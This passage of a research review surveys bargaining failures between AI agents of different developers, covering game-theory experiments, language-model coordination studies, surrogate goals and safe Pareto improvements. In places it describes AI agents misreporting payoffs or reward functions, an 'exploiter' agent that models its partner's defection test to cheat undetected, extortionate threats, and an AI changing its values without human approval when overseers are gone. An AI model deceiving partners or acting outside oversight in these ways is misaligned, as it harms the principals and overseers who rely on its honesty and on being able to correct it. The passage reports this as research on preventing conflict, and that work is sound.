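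Making one agent flexible raised the Coin Game score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. When both were flexible, the score was also 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common.

Flexibility has a price, which is easiest to see in a simpler scheme from the March draft by Stastny and colleagues. Before playing, each agent announces which welfare functions it will accept, and the pair choose at random among those they share. The payoffs for players 1 and 2 are:

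| | Player 2 insists on equality | Player 2 accepts either function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 insists on the highest total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either function | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents do quite well. But against a flexible agent, player 1 could get 4 instead of 3 by insisting, and player 2 could get 2 instead of 1.5. If both insist, they get nothing. The principals again face a game of Chicken, but now they choose how stubborn to make their agents.

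The November paper includes a proof that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If player 2's strategy comes from an equilibrium in which both always choose Stravinsky, then by the definition of an equilibrium player 1 can't earn more than 2 against it. Similarly, player 2 can't earn more than 1 against a strategy from the equilibrium in which both choose Bach. Two agents that each insist on their own favourite deal can therefore get at most 2 and 1, and both would do better by alternating. If player 2 gave in enough for player 1 to earn more than 2 by insisting, player 1 would have a reason to insist. An agent can therefore exceed this limit on robustness only by becoming exploitable, even if the agents can talk to each other.

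Stastny and colleagues show that some strategies maximise welfare when the agents share a norm, but punish any departure from that norm for ever. When two such agents with different norms meet in a repeated game, each eventually gets no more than the payoff the other could have held it to from the start.

All these experiments involved two simple agents that knew each other's payoffs. Some were small neural networks, while the LOLA agents in Bach or Stravinsky were even simpler and reacted only to both players' moves in the previous round. The flexible agents switched between just two welfare functions, following a hand-written procedure. The researchers also discarded some runs, including ones in which agents learned to divide the payoffs equally when they should have maximised the total. This made the disagreement more clear-cut than training alone would have. LOLA agents in the modified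 Coin Game mostly learned fairly equal outcomes, so there was little disagreement between them to test. The researchers left disagreements about beliefs to future work, so their results bear on equilibrium selection but not on prior selection.

### Language models from different developers

Language models have an advantage over these agents because they can talk and are trained on overlapping collections of human text, which might give them shared conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report that Clifton co-wrote, suggests that systems derived from the same underlying model may also reason about each other more easily.

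They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, from conflict, in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. They expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning, but conflict could get worse because more capable agents are better at pursuing selfish aims. Citing Stastny and colleagues, they treat incompatible ideas of a fair division as a cause of conflict, but note that it is contentious whether there is a single "right" equilibrium.

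Hammond and colleagues also ran a small test of miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. A little specialised data made the models incompatible even though they shared almost all of their training. But the drivers had no chance to agree on a rule, and the researchers chose conflicting rules deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often developers would create such a mismatch by accident.

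Evidence is mixed on models that their developers trained in the ordinary way. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models from the same family were better at coordinating without communicating, as one would expect if each developer's models have some conventions of their own. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that they performed similarly in coordination games, including a version of Bach or Stravinsky. He attributes this to the shared content of their early training, but did not test that explanation.

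In Affonso's bargaining games, models typically demanded between 32% and 51% of what was available. Two demands in that range almost never add up to more than the whole, so these models would seldom have clashed. But an equal split is an obvious convention when the players' positions are alike, and the test was not designed to show what the models would do when several unequal divisions could each reasonably be called fair.

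The closest test to Clifton's scenario comes from Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two models drew on a common pool of resources for their own private projects. They exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If the orders exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Over 720 games of four rounds, the researchers measured how much of the best possible joint reward each pair achieved:

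| Pair | Goals in strong conflict | Compatible goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 85.1% |

When goals conflicted, every mixed pair did at least as well as either member did with a copy of itself. The opposite happened with the LOLA agents, though the comparison is not exact because two copies of a language model have not practised this game together, as LOLA partners had. Still, a difference in developer did not by itself make bargaining harder. Yao and colleagues suggest that varied behaviour may help when both sides want the same resources.

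The failures they did find had other causes. Models repeated poor early plans, split resources equally when an unequal division would have served both better, or agreed on a plan and then ordered something else. When the models in one mixed pair could see each other's projects, their joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but they found the best plan no more often. Threatening language appeared in only 2.4% of rounds. These models were mostly bad at carrying out a joint plan and did not hold out for rival principles. None was a leading model even when tested, so later models may fail less often or in other ways.

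Copies of a single model can also miss agreements that would benefit all sides. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a Qwen model play the representatives of three groups, one of whom proposed a plan that any of the three could veto. Half of the available plans would have benefited all three groups, yet they agreed on such a plan in only 6 of 60 games. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters accepted every plan that helped all three groups, so the failures came from the proposer's choice of plan.

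Developers' models differ most in how often they cooperate when they could gain by defecting. In Affonso's cooperation games, which included several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. Some models also rarely cooperated after an opponent defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so only 0.3% of the time, and an agent like that might never return to cooperating after a single misunderstanding.

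These tendencies change quickly. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few generations of OpenAI's smaller models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Affonso played only 16 of the 25 models against each other, mostly cheaper ones. Even results for every pairing would soon be out of date, because a developer can change how its agent treats a partner by upgrading the model.

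## What could prevent it, and what limits each remedy?

Clifton's remedies start with the principals, because they can talk to each other before they deploy anything. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, he suggests that they could build a single agent together, choose all their agents together so that they are compatible, or agree only on how their agents will handle the most dangerous disputes. Whatever the principals don't settle is left to agents that may clash. Later proposals are meant to reduce the harm when bargaining still fails.

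### Building one agent together

With a joint AI system, there would be no second demand to clash with the first, just as if the baker and the florist had hired the same broker. No agent would have to enforce a deal on another. But the principals would need to agree on what the system should do when their goals conflict, or on how to share its ownership. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for CLR, Stefan Torges tentatively considers a joint system the better option for the world. He also thinks developers would find it harder to back out of one than out of a technical standard.

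However, a joint system prevents conflict only between the developers who take part, and they still have to bargain over who controls it. Rival teams would be expensive to merge and manage, and competition law might hinder a merger. Torges knew of no case in which organisations had built one system instead of several just to solve a coordination problem. Countries joined CERN and the International Space Station because they needed each other's money or expertise. He expects competing national AI projects to be especially reluctant to build a joint system.

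### Agreeing on every agent

The principals could keep separate agents but agree on every agent's learning algorithm. The agents would jointly maximise a welfare function and punish any agent that deviated. A learning algorithm also determines how an agent forms beliefs, so in principle this agreement would solve the prior selection problem too.

Clifton and Riché built a simple version called learning tit-for-tat. Like the tit-for-tat agents described earlier, each agent has one policy for cooperating, here by maximising total reward, and another for punishing. It sees its partner's actions but not the algorithm behind them, so it infers whether the partner is cooperating by comparing how well two models explain those actions. In one model, the partner is learning to maximise total reward, while the other allows almost any behaviour. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent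 punishes its partner for one episode of 20 moves and announces the punishment so that the partner doesn't mistake it for a new betrayal.

Clifton and Riché studied how strict an agent's test for defection should be, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per step, and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. One principal chose how readily its agent would punish. The other had the same choice but could also use an "exploiter", which simulates its partner's test and defects when it expects to escape detection. Each pairing played for 4,000 steps, and the results became the payoffs of a game between the principals. In that game's only Nash equilibrium, the first principal averages −1.23 and the second −1.08.

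Both principals do much better than they would under mutual defection, but cheating explains only part of why they fall short of −1. In this equilibrium, the second principal deploys the exploiter just 12% of the time and otherwise uses an honest agent that punishes on little evidence. Even two honest, lenient agents averaged −1.11, presumably because they were still learning and sometimes punished by mistake. The difference between the two principals may also be partly noise, since the standard errors were as large as 0.1. By the end of longer runs, every pairing had come within 0.03 of full cooperation.

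The algorithm assumes that each agent knows the other's reward function. Without that knowledge, a principal could gain by misreporting what its agent wants, as in Shah and Marden's proof. The training method also relies on adding up rewards step by step, which works for total payoff but not for Nash's product of gains. A commenter on Clifton's essay raised the more basic concern that there may be no equilibrium that maximises a simple welfare function. For example, the deal with the highest total payoff might leave one player with less than it could guarantee itself alone, and then no punishment could make that player accept it.

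Clifton didn't think the algorithm had much real-world use. In his 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wrote that its value lay in illustrating the strategic issues and giving him and Riché practice with the methods. An agreement this detailed would also require rival developers to share or verify each other's designs, which they have commercial and military reasons to avoid.

### Agreeing on rules for the worst disputes

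Principals who can't agree on the full design of their agents might still agree on how those agents will settle the few disputes that could turn catastrophic. They would need a welfare function for ranking proposed deals and a punishment for an agent that rejects the top-ranked one. They would also need a way to reach a common probability when one side has private information.

The agents could each report a probability and take the average, but that rewards lying. In the earlier threat example, Target gives in if the chance that Threatener can commit is above 0.1. Suppose the public evidence supports 0.15. If Target reports 0.01 and Threatener reports 0.15, the average falls to 0.08 and Target keeps its resources. Threatener has a similar incentive to report a number that is too high. If both lie as much as they can, Target reports 0, Threatener reports 1, and the average is 0.5 whatever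 the evidence.

Clifton suggests that the principals agree in advance on a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a probability fits the data both agents have seen. The agents adopt the probability with the lowest score, so neither has to report a belief. Suppose their shared records contain 20 past threats that the targets refused, three of which the threateners carried out. Squared error, a common loss function, is lowest at 3/20, so the agents would use 0.15 as the probability that a refused threat is carried out.

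The principals would still have to choose which data count. If they used only the latest 12 refusals, and one of those 12 threateners had followed through, the figure would be about 0.08 and Target would no longer have to pay. If no target had ever refused, they would need a tiebreaker, which amounts to choosing a prior. Clifton also left open how an agent should decide whether to use the procedure in a particular dispute.

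Torges adds that developers may be unable to write a prior or a fairness rule directly into a neural network, because the network represents such things only implicitly. He expects them to agree on aspects of training instead, such as the rewards, the practice environments, the instructions for human overseers, or written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining.

Agents may also disagree about more than one probability. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a family of methods for building a shared model of the whole dispute. In its example, two agents play Chicken with noisy estimates of the payoffs. Each uses its own estimate to work out which player should yield to give the higher total payoff, then acts on the answer. The agents often reach different answers, and a quarter of the time neither yields.

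Under Clifton's procedure, the agents first report their payoff tables. If the tables are similar enough, the agents average them and play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the averaged game. If not, each suspects the other of lying and acts on its own estimate. This rule discourages large lies, because a liar risks losing the deal, but it also means that honest agents with very different estimates will sometimes fail to agree.

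Clifton thought the procedure could make things worse. The agents might agree on a model in which fighting is sometimes the equilibrium, or on one that is wrong. For instance, two sides that both underestimate the risk of false alarms could agree to put nuclear weapons on a hair trigger. Training agents to build such models might also encourage them to maximise a utility function in other situations, where doing so would be dangerous. The principals would still face both selection problems when choosing how to train their agents for the procedure.

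### Making failed bargaining less costly

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent but doesn't itself care about, in the hope that others will threaten this goal instead of something valuable. Surrogate goals don't require anyone to settle what is fair or whose beliefs are right. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

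Suppose Threatener can spend 50 on an attack that would cost Target's principal 100. The principal designs Target to respond to a threat to burn 49 of Threatener's own money exactly as it would to a threat of that attack. Threatener now prefers to threaten the burning, since it is slightly cheaper and just as likely to work. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Threat of attack: Target's principal, Threatener | Threat to burn money: Target's principal, Threatener |
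| --- | --- | --- |
| Target gives in | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Target refuses and Threatener carries out the threat | −100, −50 | 0, −49 |

If the agents misjudge each other, Threatener burns its money and the principal loses nothing. Target still gives in as often as before, so the principal is no better protected against extortion. Burning the money also needs to be about as bad for Threatener as carrying out the original threat. If Threatener lost only 1 by burning the money, it could make many more threats.

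Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea as safe Pareto improvements. The change is hard to make credible. Threatener has no reason to switch threats unless it can verify that Target treats the two alike, and this could require detailed knowledge of how Target makes decisions.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, assume complete transparency, in that their agents are programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant demands its own principal's favourite, they arrange no meeting and both principals get nothing. A "renegotiation" program makes the same demand, but if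 the demands clash and the other program is also a renegotiation program, both can move to the third slot.

This safety net wouldn't encourage an assistant to hold out, because in the third slot each principal gets only what it would have got by conceding completely. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove a general version of this result. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, including that other players won't punish a willingness to renegotiate, each player does at least as well in expectation with a program that can fall back on such an outcome. If all the players use these programs, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal deal. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

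Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, need less transparency. They use promises that others can check afterwards, so courts or reputations could enforce them. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. Instead of acting, they write their choices on slips of paper, reveal them together, and carry out a plan they have agreed for each combination:

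| Choices | Payoffs without the scheme | Payoffs with the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy and the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the incentives don't change and each country should write down whatever it would have done otherwise. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, but this formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve by tossing a coin between the first and last rows of the original game.) The plans for the other two rows use lotteries over claims to the whole seaway, which neither country would normally risk making. Both countries benefit even if each expects the other to back down, a belief that would stop them from agreeing on any single division.

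The scheme depends on finding better outcomes that the players would not normally reach, and many games have none. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, therefore add payments, including to outsiders. In one game of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. Each player writes down a move, but they agree to act out an outcome without a crash whatever they write. If both write "dare", they together pay 24 to an investor who bought the right to that money beforehand, which leaves each player with −9, as a crash would have. An investor who expects each player to dare one time in six, independently of the other, would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for this right, and the players share the price.

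This assumes that players can transfer any amount of value without loss, whereas a war between AI systems might destroy things that no payment could replace. It also assumes that the players make no other commitments before the sale and that the price doesn't affect how they play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Both payments and the option to burn value made improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they can divide the gains in many ways. The random payoffs may also not resemble those of real disputes.

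*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who chooses the game that others will play. It shows how the outsider could sometimes identify the better game without predicting which equilibrium the players would reach.

Safe Pareto improvements can also fail because agents may demand more when they expect a clash to do less damage. An agent that would have demanded 50% might demand 60%, for example. DiGiovanni expects other agents to anticipate this and to take part only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands. How they could verify this remains an open question.

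Developers might also rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a prudent-sounding rule that forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval. Under this rule, an AI whose overseers had died in a war could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how researchers could test models for behaviour that would prevent safe Pareto improvements.

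### Who should act, and when?

Torges argues that today's developers are better placed to coordinate than later AI systems. More capable agents will know which bargaining rule favours them, so they may fight over the rule just as they would over resources. If they look for another rule to choose between bargaining rules, they face the same problem again. Developers know much less about who would gain from each rule, but they can see that a catastrophic conflict would hurt them all.

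Developers may not stay ignorant of which bargaining rule would favour their agent. The baker got £70 under Nash's rule because the baker had a good alternative to the van, and a developer with a clear lead could predict that the same rule would favour its agent. Torges models the developers as playing Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which they too could fail to coordinate. If one developer deploys first, the next can adapt to it, but in a close race both may commit before seeing what the other has done.

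Torges prefers a joint system but suspects that separate, compatible systems would be easier to arrange. Developers would have little need to police an agreement on compatible features, since any developer that broke it would hurt itself. He also suggests tournaments between different labs' systems and a requirement to test each new system against existing ones. But the testing requirement could backfire by encouraging developers to race to deploy first so that everyone else has to adapt to them.

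Some people would leave all of this to later AI systems, which should be much better at designing cooperative agents. Torges thinks advanced agents might reason their way to principles that both can accept, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce agents that reason this way. Clifton's reasons to start now include the dangers of early misalignment, bargaining over successors and a lack of time. He adds that developers might jump straight to very capable systems without first building trustworthy assistants to help them. He also argues that knowing which bargaining failures are unavoidable would help people judge how long several AI powers could coexist and how much they would lose through conflict.

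DiGiovanni concedes more to the objection. He thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but he doesn't consider this almost certain, because early systems or their developers might make commitments that rule out these improvements. His case for acting now is narrower, since developers would only have to keep the option open and could choose bargaining rules later.

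In April 2026, CLR was still preparing to make this case to AI companies. It planned to ask for inexpensive precautions, such as adding good material about safe Pareto improvements to training data. DiGiovanni's agenda mentions no agreement among developers on how their agents should bargain with each other. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the agenda is a research plan and does not survey industry practice.
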